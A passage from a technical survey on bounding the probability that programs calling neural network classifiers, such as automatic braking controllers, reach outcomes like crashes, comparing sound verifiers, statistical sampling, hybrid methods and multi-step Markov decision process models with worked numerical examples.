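Mangal and colleagues sketch a search that would apply PROLIP to one box after another and add up the probabilities of the boxes that satisfy the property, but they leave open how to choose the boxes. The total is also limited, because each box contributes at most the square of its mass, and the sum of these squares is never larger than the largest mass. Dividing the latent space into N parts of equal mass, for example, limits the total to 1/N. The search stops with a proof when the total reaches a required probability such as 0.9, so it can succeed only if a single box has a mass of at least 0.9. A verifier that bounds the probability of a class would not have this problem, since it needs only one random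 image and would therefore add the masses themselves, which sum to 1.

The experiments tested PROLIP on individual boxes and did not run the search. The generators produce handwritten digits or small color photographs from 100 latent variables. Mangal and colleagues chose five random latent vectors and put boxes around each, extending 0.00001, 0.001 or 0.1 in every direction. For the digits, the bound on the classifier's sensitivity was between 10.7 and 17.5 for the smallest boxes and 115.4 for every larger box.

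Mangal and colleagues explain that when a box is beyond a certain size, the computed range of images covers the classifier's entire input space. Boxes that extend 0.001 in each direction already exceed that size. PROLIP then analyzes the classifier as if it might receive any image. A verifier that used the same ranges to decide a class would leave every such box undecided unless the classifier gave all possible images the same class.

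These boxes have almost no probability. Even at the center of a 100-dimensional standard normal distribution, a box that extends 0.001 in each direction has a mass of about 10⁻³¹⁰. Covering half of the latent space by probability would take more than 10³⁰⁹ boxes of this size, and each would still be too large. Even the largest boxes in the experiments have a mass of at most about 10⁻¹¹⁰. Boxes could be larger if the bounds on the generator's output were tighter, or if the boxes were narrow only in the latent variables that affect the decision, but the experiments included neither change.

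ApproxLine thus gives very narrow intervals on a set of probability zero, while PROLIP covers sets whose probability is positive but far too small to matter. Neither experiment gives an informative bound on how often a classifier returns a given class for images drawn from the generator's whole distribution.

Such a bound would still apply only to generated images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which also uses generators to specify the inputs that a classifier must handle, points out that the quality of the specification depends on how well the generator captures changes in real images. It proposes having people check the generated images and the verifier's counterexamples. If a generator never produces a snow-covered road, the verifier's interval for the crash probability does not account for snow, even if the interval is narrow.

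## What sampling can show about the undecided mass

The experiments on image generators left open how often a classifier returns a given class for randomly generated images. This is easy to estimate by drawing 10,000 random latent vectors, generating and classifying the images, and counting those assigned to the class. Every run takes exactly one branch, so no cell is undecided, and the size of the network affects only the running time. However, sampling gives a confidence statement, which may be wrong, instead of an interval that certainly contains the true probability.

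### Hoeffding's inequality

Suppose a program produces an outcome with probability p, and n independent runs produce it with frequency q. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

P(|q − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

For n = 10,000, the right-hand side equals 0.01 when ε is 0.0163. So 10,000 runs give an error of at most 0.0163 with 99% confidence, whether the program has two inputs or a hundred. The 99% means that if many people repeated the procedure, at most about 1% of them would get an interval that does not contain p.

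More confidence takes little extra work. With the same 10,000 runs, the chance that the error exceeds 0.0327 is at most about one in a billion. But halving the error requires four times as many runs. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calculates that a standard bound of this type needs over 55 million runs to compare a probability with a threshold of 0.1 at a precision of 0.001. For a large image network, this would take more than 1,000 hours on a graphics card. If the true probability is 0.3, far from the threshold, the paper's own method needs only 4,246 runs.

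For the two-input braking car, the grid is more efficient than sampling. It needs 229 score-limit computations to bound the braking probability to an interval 0.0615 wide, while sampling needs about 2,800 runs for the same width. With five inputs, sampling is more efficient. After 6.6 million computations, the grid's interval is still 0.0934 wide, almost three times as wide as the interval from 10,000 sampling runs.

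### Rare outcomes

An error of 0.0163 is too large to be useful if the crash probability is one in a million. Even if none of 10,000 runs ends in a crash, Hoeffding's inequality only shows, with 99% confidence, that the probability is below 0.0152.

A direct calculation does better in this case. If the crash probability is p, all n runs avoid a crash with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.01 gives an upper limit on p of about 4.6/n, or 0.00046 for 10,000 runs. *CC-Cert* (2021) uses a limit of this form, a constant divided by n, as a baseline for its method of certifying neural networks. The table shows how many crash-free runs it takes to establish an upper limit with 99% confidence.

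| Upper limit on the crash probability | Runs needed, Hoeffding | Runs needed, direct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23,026 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2.3 million | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 trillion | 4.6 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 · 10¹⁸ | 4.6 billion |

The last row matters for a proposal in *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026). Regulators would set an acceptable failure probability for each high-risk AI system, and developers would show by sampling that their system stays below it. For automatic emergency braking, the paper adopts 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, the limit for critical functions in aviation, and suggests using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the number of samples in advance. At a million runs per second, the 2.3 · 10¹⁸ runs this requires would take about 73,000 years. The direct calculation requires 4.6 billion runs, which would take 77 minutes, but they would show that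 the system meets the limit only if none of them failed.

RoMA, a tool for testing individual inputs, needs far fewer runs because it assumes the scores follow a known type of distribution. It perturbs an input at random many times, records the highest score of any wrong class each time, and fits a normal distribution to these scores, transforming them first if necessary. The tail of the fitted distribution gives the estimated failure probability. On small aircraft networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of exact counts and took under 16 minutes, while the counts took hours. This is weak support for a limit of 10⁻⁹, since an error of 0.01 is ten million times larger. Testing whether the sampled scores look normal also can't check the part of the tail beyond the samples.

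### Sampling only the undecided cells

A verifier and a sampler can share the work. On the 32-by-32 grid of the two-input example, 496 cells are certain to brake, 465 are certain to continue, and 63 are undecided. The braking probability is therefore

0.4844 + 0.0615 · t

where t is the share of the undecided mass that brakes.

To estimate t, one picks an undecided cell at random, draws a point in it and runs the network, 10,000 times in all. Hoeffding's inequality gives t to within 0.0163 with 99% confidence. The error in the braking probability is then 0.0615 · 0.0163, or about 0.001. Since the two branches differ in crash risk by 0.19, the error in the crash probability is 0.0002. If the sampled shares happen to match the true ones, the results are:

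| Method | Bounds on the crash probability | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Grid alone | [0.0963, 0.1080] | certain |
| 10,000 samples from the whole square | [0.1019, 0.1081] | 99% confidence |
| Grid, then 10,000 samples from undecided cells | [0.1048, 0.1052] | 99% confidence |

Sampling the whole square would take 2.6 million runs to match the last row.

The combined result holds only with 99% confidence, because an unlucky sample can give a wrong value for t. The resulting error is limited, since the crash probability certainly lies in [0.0963, 0.1080] regardless of the samples, so a developer can report both intervals. The 99% also assumes that the samples are independent and that their number is fixed in advance, so a developer who keeps sampling until the interval looks good needs a different formula.

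Researchers used this idea on ordinary programs before applying it to neural networks. *Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* (2020) describes a tool called qCoral, which covers the solutions of a program's path conditions with boxes. Some boxes contain only solutions, so the tool samples only those that may contain both solutions and other points. *What's the Over/Under?* (2018) estimates how many states satisfy a query in an example from the study of information leaks. Sampling alone put the number between 72 and 81. After a sound analysis had found 41 states that certainly satisfy the query, the same samples gave 74 to 80. For neural networks, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, propose first computing a region that contains all violations of a robustness property, then sampling to estimate how much of that region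 violates it.

The verifier helps more when it can decide more of the mass. If the undecided mass is m, then by Hoeffding's inequality each sample from the undecided cells does as much to tighten the bound as 1/m² samples from the whole input space. For the five-input car, about 400,000 score-limit computations reduce m to 0.186, so each sample replaces about 29. With 10,000 samples, this saves 280,000 runs of the network, which is fewer than the computations the verifier needed. The verifier saves work overall only if the developer needs considerably more than 10,000 samples.

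Sampling only from the undecided cells can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to bound the probability of a rare outcome. Suppose a verifier has proved that a crash is impossible except in undecided cells with a total mass of 0.0001. If n samples from these cells produce no crash, the upper limit on the crash probability is 0.0001 · 4.6/n. Showing that this probability is below 10⁻⁹ then takes about 460,000 runs instead of 4.6 billion.

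### Telling slack from a real crossing

Samples can also show why a cell is undecided. Suppose the program brakes on one sampled input in a cell and continues on another. Because the score is continuous, it changes sign somewhere on the straight line between them, so the decision boundary crosses the cell. This proves, with no confidence level needed, that tighter score limits cannot decide the cell. The verifier has to split it or use a method such as BaB-prob that can count part of a crossed cell.

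In the second form of the braking network, whose score limits have slack, 124 cells of the 32-by-32 grid are undecided. Sampling each of them ten times takes 1,240 runs. The boundary cuts 32 of these cells in half, and there is a 94% chance that the samples include both classes in every one of the 32. If they do, this proves that tighter limits cannot decide those cells, which have a total mass of 0.031.

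In each of the other 92 cells, which have a total mass of 0.090, all the samples have the same class. Tighter limits would settle only the 61 cells that are undecided only because of slack. The other 31 touch the boundary at a single corner, which a random sample will never hit, so the samples can't show which cells tighter limits would settle.

Even if a few samples from a cell all belong to one class, the other class may still fill much of the cell. After ten matching samples, one can conclude with 99% confidence only that the other class fills less than 37% of the cell. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 459 matching samples.

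RF-ProVe, a tool by Marzari and colleagues, trains many decision trees on sampled inputs and keeps the boxes in which every sample has the desired property. On two control tasks, about 3.5% of the volume of these boxes lacked the property. When the tool also tested each box with up to 1,379 new samples and discarded any box that failed, the share dropped to 0.3%.

### ε-ProVe

Samples can also replace the score limits altogether. ε-ProVe (Marzari et al., AAAI 2024) runs the network on 3,500 random inputs from a cell and treats the lowest and highest scores as the limits. It then applies the usual three-way test, in which a cell without negative scores counts as safe, and repeatedly splits undecided cells until they reach a minimum size.

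Bound propagation overestimates the range of the score, whereas sampling underestimates it. ε-ProVe uses sampling, so loose bounds never leave a cell undecided, but the tool may label a cell safe when it contains a small unsafe pocket. A 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks limits the size of such pockets. With probability 1 − Rⁿ, at least a fraction R of the cell scores no lower than the lowest of n sampled scores. For R = 0.995 and 99.9% confidence, a single cell needs 1,379 samples. For this to hold in 10,000 cells at once with the same confidence, each cell needs about 3,220 samples, so 3,500 is enough.

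A second guarantee concerns how much of the safe region the tool finds. It requires R to exceed 1 − ε^d, where ε is the minimum width of a cell and d is the number of inputs, with the input space scaled to a unit cube. With five inputs and R = 0.995, ε must be at least 0.35. At that width the guaranteed coverage is zero, so evidence of coverage for larger networks has to come from experiments.

| Network | Inputs | Safe share, ε-ProVe | Time | Safe share, comparison | Time |
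|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model_2_20 | 2 | 78.50% | 0.4 s | 79.1% (exact count) | 234 min |
| Model_2_56 | 2 | 43.69% | 0.3 s | 44.46% (exact count) | 196 min |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 64.72% | 60.6 s | 67.59% (a million samples) | 0.6 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.1, property φ2 | 5 | 97.47% | 26.9 s | 99.25% (a million samples) | 0.6 s |

On the two larger networks, plain sampling was faster and more precise. With a million samples, its error is at most 0.0016 with 99% confidence. As Marzari and colleagues point out, ε-ProVe also locates the safe cells, which can help a developer retrain the network. Someone who only needs the probability of an outcome does not need these locations. On the ACAS Xu network, 0.5% of each safe cell may be unsafe, which is large relative to the estimated violation rate of 0.75%.

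In a later comparison with PREMAP, a sound method, the statistical tools were faster on every task. The hardest task was to cover 90% of the inputs with a given property in a formation-flying problem. PREMAP covered 78.7% in 656 seconds without errors, and ε-ProVe covered 85% in 260 seconds before it ran into memory problems. RF-ProVe reached 90% in 66 seconds. Each statistical result was wrong on about 0.3% of the volume.

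### Sampled limits inside the network

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) presents a more recent method, PT-LiRPA, which keeps bound propagation and uses sampling only for the hidden neurons. CROWN needs limits on the input of each unstable neuron to draw its straight lines, and these limits get looser from layer to layer. PT-LiRPA instead takes the lowest and highest values from up to 350,000 random inputs, adds a margin based on the gaps between the most extreme values, and then continues as CROWN does. For a small network with a true output range of [−33, 18.9], CROWN gives [−42, 24.3] and PT-LiRPA gives [−34.9, 24.3].

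Marzari and colleagues added the method to α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, and tested it on yes-or-no problems from the VNN-COMP competition. With the method, the verifier solved all 24 problems on one set of image networks, up from 18, and all 72 on another, up from 70. The total time fell by about 70% on both. On ACAS Xu, where the verifier already solved every problem, the time fell from 26 to 16 seconds. A fourth benchmark showed no improvement.

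These results have a stated confidence of at least 99%, but the method probably does not achieve this. If each limit on a neuron fails with probability p, the formula gives a confidence of 1 − 2kp for k neurons. With 1,024 neurons, 99% confidence requires p to be below 0.000005. In a test on a network of about this size, however, the limits became looser than those of ordinary α-CROWN once p fell below 0.005. The published improvements therefore probably depend on a larger p, for which the formula guarantees nothing about the whole network. The formula also does not account for the many smaller regions that the verifier creates by splitting, each with its own samples.

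Random sampling is a poor way to find extremes when there are many inputs. A neuron that adds up 784 values, each uniform between −1 and 1, can reach 784, but the largest of 350,000 random sums is typically about 75. This gap matters if an attacker can choose the input, but in a generative program, inputs near the extreme have almost no probability, so PT-LiRPA's weaker guarantee would be enough. PT-LiRPA uses Wilks's result to show that the limits hold for at least a share R of a cell, and a verifier could count the remaining 1 − R of the cell's mass as undecided.

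### Certain or statistical guarantees

The argument for bounds that hold with certainty is that testing can miss inputs on which a system fails. In the thesis *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems* (2026), Marzari describes a robot that reliably reached its target in tests, but formal verification found a situation in which it got stuck in an endless loop. Levy and Perl, who favor statistical certificates, concede that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic region, so that an unsafe system is certified. They think regulators must explicitly allow for the small chance that a certificate is wrong.

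Their main argument is that many commercial systems are closed, and a statistical test only requires running them, while formal verification requires their weights. Their claim that formal methods cannot handle more than a few thousand neurons is too pessimistic for current tools. Without any sampling, α,β-CROWN solved 70 of the 72 problems mentioned above, on networks with about 45,000 neurons and 16 inputs. But a yes-or-no answer is easier to get than a narrow probability interval, and computing the probability exactly is #P-hard.

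Mangal and colleagues call worst-case guarantees too strong for practical networks, because real inputs come from a distribution and not from an adversary. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018) make a similar point about random noise in *PROVEN*. They certified up to about 75% more noise than a worst-case analysis by requiring the classification to stay the same with 99.99% probability instead of always.

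A method can allow some failures and still bound their probability with certainty, so allowing failures does not favor sampling. PROVEN computes its probability bounds from linear score limits and an assumed noise distribution, without drawing samples, so the bounds are certain if the assumption holds. A verifier that computes [L, U] for a generative program likewise accepts that some runs crash. The remaining dispute is whether to accept a small chance that the bounds themselves are wrong. That chance hardly matters for common outcomes, since a developer can reduce it to one in a billion, but certain bounds have a real advantage for rare outcomes if the verifier can decide nearly all the mass.

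Defenders of statistical methods can also reply that both kinds of guarantee depend on the assumed input distribution. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) considers the case where this distribution is unknown. Even the probability of a verified region must then be estimated from samples, with its own confidence interval. Levy and Perl accept the same limit for their certificates, which no longer hold if real inputs differ from those tested.

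The reply is correct about probabilities, but decided cells are easier to reuse than samples when the input distribution changes. If fog makes certain sensor readings more common, every input in a "brake" cell still makes the car brake, and the verifier only has to recompute the cells' masses. The samples came from the old distribution, so the developer must reweight them or draw new ones, and reweighting works badly if the old distribution rarely produced the readings that are now common.

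## Case studies of programs that call a classifier at every step

A car on the road classifies a new image many times a second, and each decision affects the images its camera captures next. Even if the probability bounds for a single decision are narrow, the bounds for a whole drive may be too wide to be useful.

### How undecided mass adds up

Suppose a program calls its classifier T times and that at every step, whatever happened before, at most a share δ of the input probability lies in undecided cells. A run then gets through all T steps without meeting an undecided cell with probability at least (1 − δ)^T. If the verifier can compute everything else exactly, only the remaining runs are uncertain, so

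U − L ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^T

For δ = 0.01 and T = 100, the right-hand side is 0.634. Reducing it to 0.01 requires a δ of about 0.0001. Since the undecided mass shrinks in proportion to the cell width, the cells must be 100 times narrower. This multiplies the number of undecided cells by about 100 with two inputs and by about 100 million with five.

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves the same formula for any two random processes that stay close step by step. Roughly, two states are ε-bisimilar if they look the same and each can match any move of the other with a probability at most ε lower, again reaching ε-bisimilar states. Two versions of a program that take different branches in the undecided cells are ε-bisimilar with ε = δ. The probability of any event observable within k steps differs between ε-bisimilar processes by at most 1 − (1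 − ε)^k, and this bound is tight. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) restates the result for properties that depend on finitely many steps. The bound tends to 1 as k grows, so it is useless for a program that may run forever.

The formula gives the exact width if one branch of every undecided cell leads straight to a crash and the program is otherwise safe. It is pessimistic if both branches lead to similar states. Suppose the two-input braking car faces a new, independent situation at every step, with a crash risk of 0.01 if it brakes and 0.2 if it continues. After a step without a crash, its prospects are the same whichever branch it took. On the 32-by-32 grid, where δ is 0.0615, the results are:

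| Steps | True crash probability | Bounds | Width | Width allowed by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | [0.0963, 0.1080] | 0.012 | 0.062 |
| 10 | 0.670 | [0.637, 0.681] | 0.044 | 0.470 |
| 50 | 0.996 | [0.994, 0.997] | 0.003 | 0.958 |

The interval widens at first and then narrows again, because over 50 steps the car almost certainly crashes whatever happens in the undecided cells.

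### Undecided cells as free choices

A verifier can get bounds like these for a program whose branches lead to different states by turning it into a Markov decision process, a model in which some steps are random and others are free choices. The program's random draws stay random, and the free choice is which branch to take in an undecided cell. The highest crash probability over all such choices gives U, and the lowest gives L.

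These bounds are sound even though the real network may send part of a cell down each branch. If the next state depends only on the branch, the split has the same effect as choosing a branch at random, and a random choice can't give a higher crash probability than the worst choice or a lower one than the best.

Take a car that follows another vehicle and is either far from it, near it or crashed. If the car brakes, it is far away at the next step. If it continues, it goes from far to near, or from near to crashed. The classifier's input is a fresh random draw whose distribution depends on the state:

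| State | Certain to brake | Certain to continue | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Near | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Let F(k) and N(k) be the upper bounds on the probability of a crash within k steps, starting from far and near. Continuing is always the worse choice, so

F(k + 1) = 0.5 · N(k) + 0.5 · F(k)

N(k + 1) = 0.1 + 0.9 · F(k)

with F(0) = N(0) = 0. For the lower bounds, the car brakes in every undecided cell, which changes the probability of continuing from 0.5 to 0.3 in the far state and from 0.1 to 0.05 in the near state. Over ten steps from the far state, the crash probability lies in [0.102, 0.276]. The general formula with δ = 0.2 would allow a width of 0.893.

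If the verifier has time to refine only one of the two undecided cells, it can compare them by switching the choice in one cell at a time. Braking in the undecided far cell lowers the upper bound from 0.276 to 0.197, while braking in the undecided near cell instead lowers it to 0.147. The near cell is therefore the better one to split, although it has only a quarter of the mass.

If splitting a cell leaves a fifth of it undecided and divides the rest equally between the branches, splitting the near cell gives [0.141, 0.226] and splitting the far cell gives [0.122, 0.248]. A rule that always picks the heaviest cell, as ProbabilityBounds does for single decisions, would split the far cell first, even though that leaves the wider interval. After the near cell is split, the far cell matters more and should be split next.

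In loops, the free choices can also make the bounds too wide for another reason. A Markov decision process can take one branch on the first visit to a cell and the other on the second, whereas the real network always gives the same output for the same input. This makes no difference in the example, because continuing is the worse choice at every step.

### When the next input depends on the last

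In most control tasks, the classifier's next input depends on the exact position and speed that the last action produced, so it is not an independent sample. A verifier that stores only the current cell loses this information.

In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of error in their method. Policy error arises in cells where the network may return several actions, because the method assumes that the worst of these actions is possible anywhere in the cell. Transition error arises when the possible next positions overlap several cells, because the method assigns all the probability to the worst cell.

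Transition error can be large even when every action is known. Suppose a car is between 100 and 110 m from an obstacle and moves 12 m closer at each step. With cells 10 m wide, the possible positions after one step run from 88 to 98 m and overlap two cells. The verifier then has to allow for the car being anywhere in the worse cell, which runs from 80 to 90 m. In the model, the car can come within 10 m of the obstacle after five steps, but in reality it needs at least eight. Halving the cell width raises the model's figure to seven.

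Katz and colleagues illustrate their method with an agent that crosses a slippery square with a pit in the middle. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. The method assigns a probability of 1 to every cell that touches the pit and works outward from there. A coarse partition greatly overestimates the probability of falling in, while a fine one takes much more computation.

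To reduce policy error, the method splits only cells with several possible actions, down to a minimum size. Before calling a neural network verifier, it can run the network at a cell's corners. If two corners get different actions, the cell needs splitting anyway, so the verifier call is unnecessary. The method then splits safety-critical regions further while computing the probabilities, which follows the same idea as splitting the near cell first. The case study applies the method to aircraft collision avoidance networks loosely inspired by ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu.

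### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by rewarding good results. If the actions are discrete, such as pushing left or right, a neural policy is a classifier that the control program calls at every step.

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) verifies deep reinforcement learning policies with a tool called MOSAIC. The only randomness in the experiments is a fault that executes an action twice with probability 0.2. From a single start state, seven steps allow at most 2⁷ = 128 combinations of faults, so a computer could try them all. The hard part is bounding the failure probability for infinitely many start states at once.

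MOSAIC starts with a box of start states and computes a box that contains all possible next states. If the policy takes different actions in different parts of this box, the tool splits it with the usual three-way test until each part has a single action. The Markov decision process then includes a nondeterministic choice among the parts. This choice is necessary even if the tool finds the boundary exactly, because the tool doesn't track where in the box the state lies. Bacci and Parker prove that the worst choices give an upper bound on the failure probability. To improve this bound, they split start boxes whose bounds are too high and repeat the analysis.

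The tool was tested on a pendulum, which has two state variables, and on a pole balanced on a moving cart, which has four. Both policies have three layers of 64 neurons. The analysis covered seven steps and took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart. The pendulum's model had up to 160,000 states at first and 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement. Refinement lowered the bounds for many start regions, and for some of them the tool proved that failure within seven steps is impossible.

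Some policies return a probability for each action, and the program samples an action from these probabilities. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) model such policies with an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition probability may take any value in a given interval. A policy that always brakes in a region has the interval [1, 1] for braking, and an undecided cell of an ordinary classifier has [0, 1]. A probabilistic policy may have [0.6, 0.8], which the verifier narrows by splitting the region.

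To bound an action's probability from above, the verifier should combine the highest possible network output for that action with the lowest possible outputs for the others. (The formula in the paper uses 1 minus those lowest outputs, presumably a misprint. With two actions whose outputs are both fixed at 0, it would give an upper bound of 0.27 instead of 0.5.)

The policies in these experiments have two hidden layers. The table gives the upper bounds on the failure probability for different shapes of region.

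| Task | State variables | Neurons per layer | Steps | Upper bound, boxes | Upper bound, octagons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, small start region | 2 | 32 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Bouncing ball, large start region | 2 | 32 | 20 | 0.006 to 0.63 | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 4 | 64 | 7 | 0.040 to 0.62 | 0.031 to 0.12 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 64 | 6 | 0.057 | timed out |

The ranges for boxes and octagons come from different settings. For cruise control, the bound of 0.62 took 29 minutes and the bound of 0.031 took 152, so at least 0.589 of the looser bound is due to the method rather than the policy. The faster run stopped splitting when the probability intervals were at most 0.5 wide, compared with 0.33 for the slower run. The faster run also reused an older, larger region whenever a new region lay inside it, which saves work but loosens the bounds.

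Octagons, which can also limit sums and differences of two variables, reduced the bound for the ball with the large start region from 0.63 to 0, taking 33 minutes instead of 30. Octagons probably helped because a step links position and speed, and a box cannot represent that link. More general shapes, with sides chosen to follow the decision boundary, did not help on cruise control and in some settings gave much worse bounds than octagons.

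Bacci and Parker typically checked as many steps as they could within three hours, and most of that time went into building the model. The seven steps they checked for cruise control are few compared with a real drive, and the bounds would probably be wider over more steps.

Neither study gives a lower bound, so the intervals [L, U] are unknown. An upper bound of 0.031 could mean that the car crashes in 3% of runs from its worst start state, or that it never crashes. In the later study, Bacci and Parker mention a smaller value, which combines the worst choice of region with the best transition probabilities. They say it may help guide refinement but need not be a lower bound. A valid lower bound would use the best choice for both, and would count a region as failed only if every state in it had failed.

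### Classifier regions computed exactly

For a small ReLU classifier with few inputs, a verifier can compute the exact region of each class, so no part of the input space is undecided. *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) does this for a car looking for a parking spot in a 4-by-4 square. A network with 14 hidden neurons takes the car's two coordinates and returns one of 16 grid cells. The paper's tool works backward through the network's layers to divide the square into 62 polygons, each with a single class.

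The car's planner receives only the class, not the coordinates, so the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The free choices are now the car's moves, which the planner picks. Yan and colleagues look for the strategy with the highest expected reward. A reward after k steps is multiplied by 0.8^k, so rewards far in the future hardly matter.

If the car starts at a random point in a given region, the reward of the best strategy lies between 2047.9992 and 2048. Computing these bounds took 99 seconds. The narrow interval shows that exact regions can prevent errors from accumulating, at least in a problem this small.

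The verifier must split the 62 polygons further, because two points in the same polygon get the same class now but may get different classes after the next move. On a road from 0 to 4 with a class boundary at 2, for example, a car that moves 0.5 to the right per step crosses the boundary in one step from [1.5, 2), in two steps from [1, 1.5), and so on. The solution for the random start in the parking example contains 36,467 regions. In an 8-by-8 version with obstacles, 64 classes and 15 hidden neurons, one solution contains 1.4 million regions and took half an hour to compute.

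Yan, Santos and colleagues prove in *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) that such a division exists for a related two-player model. For any joint action, they can refine the classifier's regions so that all states in one region move to the same regions with the same probabilities. Their example has two cars with two coordinates each and a classifier with ten hidden neurons. One car tries to park, and the other tries to crash into it. The second driver's choices enter the calculation much like the worst choices in undecided cells, but refinement cannot remove them because the driver really has a choice.

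The exact method also depends on how the system moves. In the 2023 study, Yan and colleagues apply it to a vertical collision avoidance system with three state variables and nine networks of 16 hidden neurons. They note that the nonlinear motion in HorizontalCAS, a similar system for horizontal turns, would bend the polytopes into shapes their method cannot represent.

The results for the vertical system also show why bounds on discounted reward do not replace bounds on crash probability. The penalty for a near collision is 1,000 points, reduced by a quarter for each step of delay. For one set of start states, the best strategy's expected reward lies between −1.24 and 0. If the danger is ten steps away, the penalty shrinks to 56 points, so the probability of a near collision under this strategy is at most 0.022. If it is 20 steps away, the penalty is only 3.2 points, and the same reward bound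 allows a probability of up to 0.39.

### Error rates in place of the network

None of these methods would work for a car with a camera, because the network is too large and nobody can write down the distribution of the images. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) replace the network with measured error rates. Their model of emergency braking represents the detector by its probability of detecting the obstacle at each distance, so it doesn't contain any images. The verifier needs only an interval for each probability.

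They construct the intervals in three steps:

1. They divide the distances into bins.
2. For each bin, they count how often the detector noticed the obstacle in recorded data and compute a confidence interval for the detection rate. To be 99% confident in 200 bins at once, they need 99.995% confidence in each.
3. They widen each interval, because the rate can change within a bin. To estimate by how much, they fit a smooth curve to all the data and take the difference between its highest and lowest values in the bin.

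The choice of bin width involves a tradeoff. In one of their experiments, a simulated detector notices the obstacle with probability 0.5 at 35 m, and this probability falls by about 0.025 per meter. Suppose there were 181,000 independent data points, spread evenly over 200 m. For the bin centered on 35 m, the calculation gives approximately:

| Bin width | Data points in bin | Confidence interval | Widening | Final interval |
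|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 9,050 | ± 0.02 | ± 0.245 | [0.24, 0.76] |
| 1 m | 905 | ± 0.07 | ± 0.025 | [0.41, 0.59] |
| 0.1 m | 90 | ± 0.23 | ± 0.002 | [0.27, 0.73] |

Wide bins obscure changes in the detection rate, and narrow bins contain too little data to estimate it well. Even the best of these intervals is 0.18 wide, and the widths accumulate over the steps, as undecided mass does.

Cleaveland and colleagues then combined the intervals with a model of the car's motion and braking into an interval Markov decision process. They tested it in the driving simulator CARLA with YOLO11, a neural object detector. The 181,000 data points came from 500 runs toward a parked car at 6 m/s. In another 500 runs, the car started 50 m away at 20 m/s and braked in response to the detector's output. It crashed in 330 of them, which puts the true crash probability between 0.62 and 0.70 with 95% confidence.

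For every bin width tested, the computed interval contained this whole range. Without the third step, it did so only for narrow bins. An earlier method, which uses the measured rates without confidence intervals, never produced an interval containing the true value. With wide bins, however, the full method's intervals were also quite wide.

This approach makes image inputs manageable because the size of the network no longer matters and the verifier doesn't need its weights. The model has only a few variables, such as distance and speed, so a standard tool can compute its best and worst cases. But the bounds are proven to hold only with a chosen probability, and only if the widening in the third step is large enough. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this condition largely held in their case studies but leave a theoretical investigation to future work.

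The confidence intervals also require independent data. A 10 m bin contains about 18 of each run's 362 data points, and consecutive images look much alike, so the bin has less information than its number of data points suggests.

A more serious problem is that the model draws each detection result independently of earlier ones, with a probability that depends only on the distance. Suppose a detector misses the obstacle 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, it misses ten times in a row with probability 10⁻¹⁰. But if all the misses come from the 10% of drives that take place in fog, the probability is 0.1. Lowering the model's detection rate from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the estimate only to about 10⁻⁷. The bounds held in the simulator, but on real roads a developer would have to include fog as a separate state with its own detection rates.
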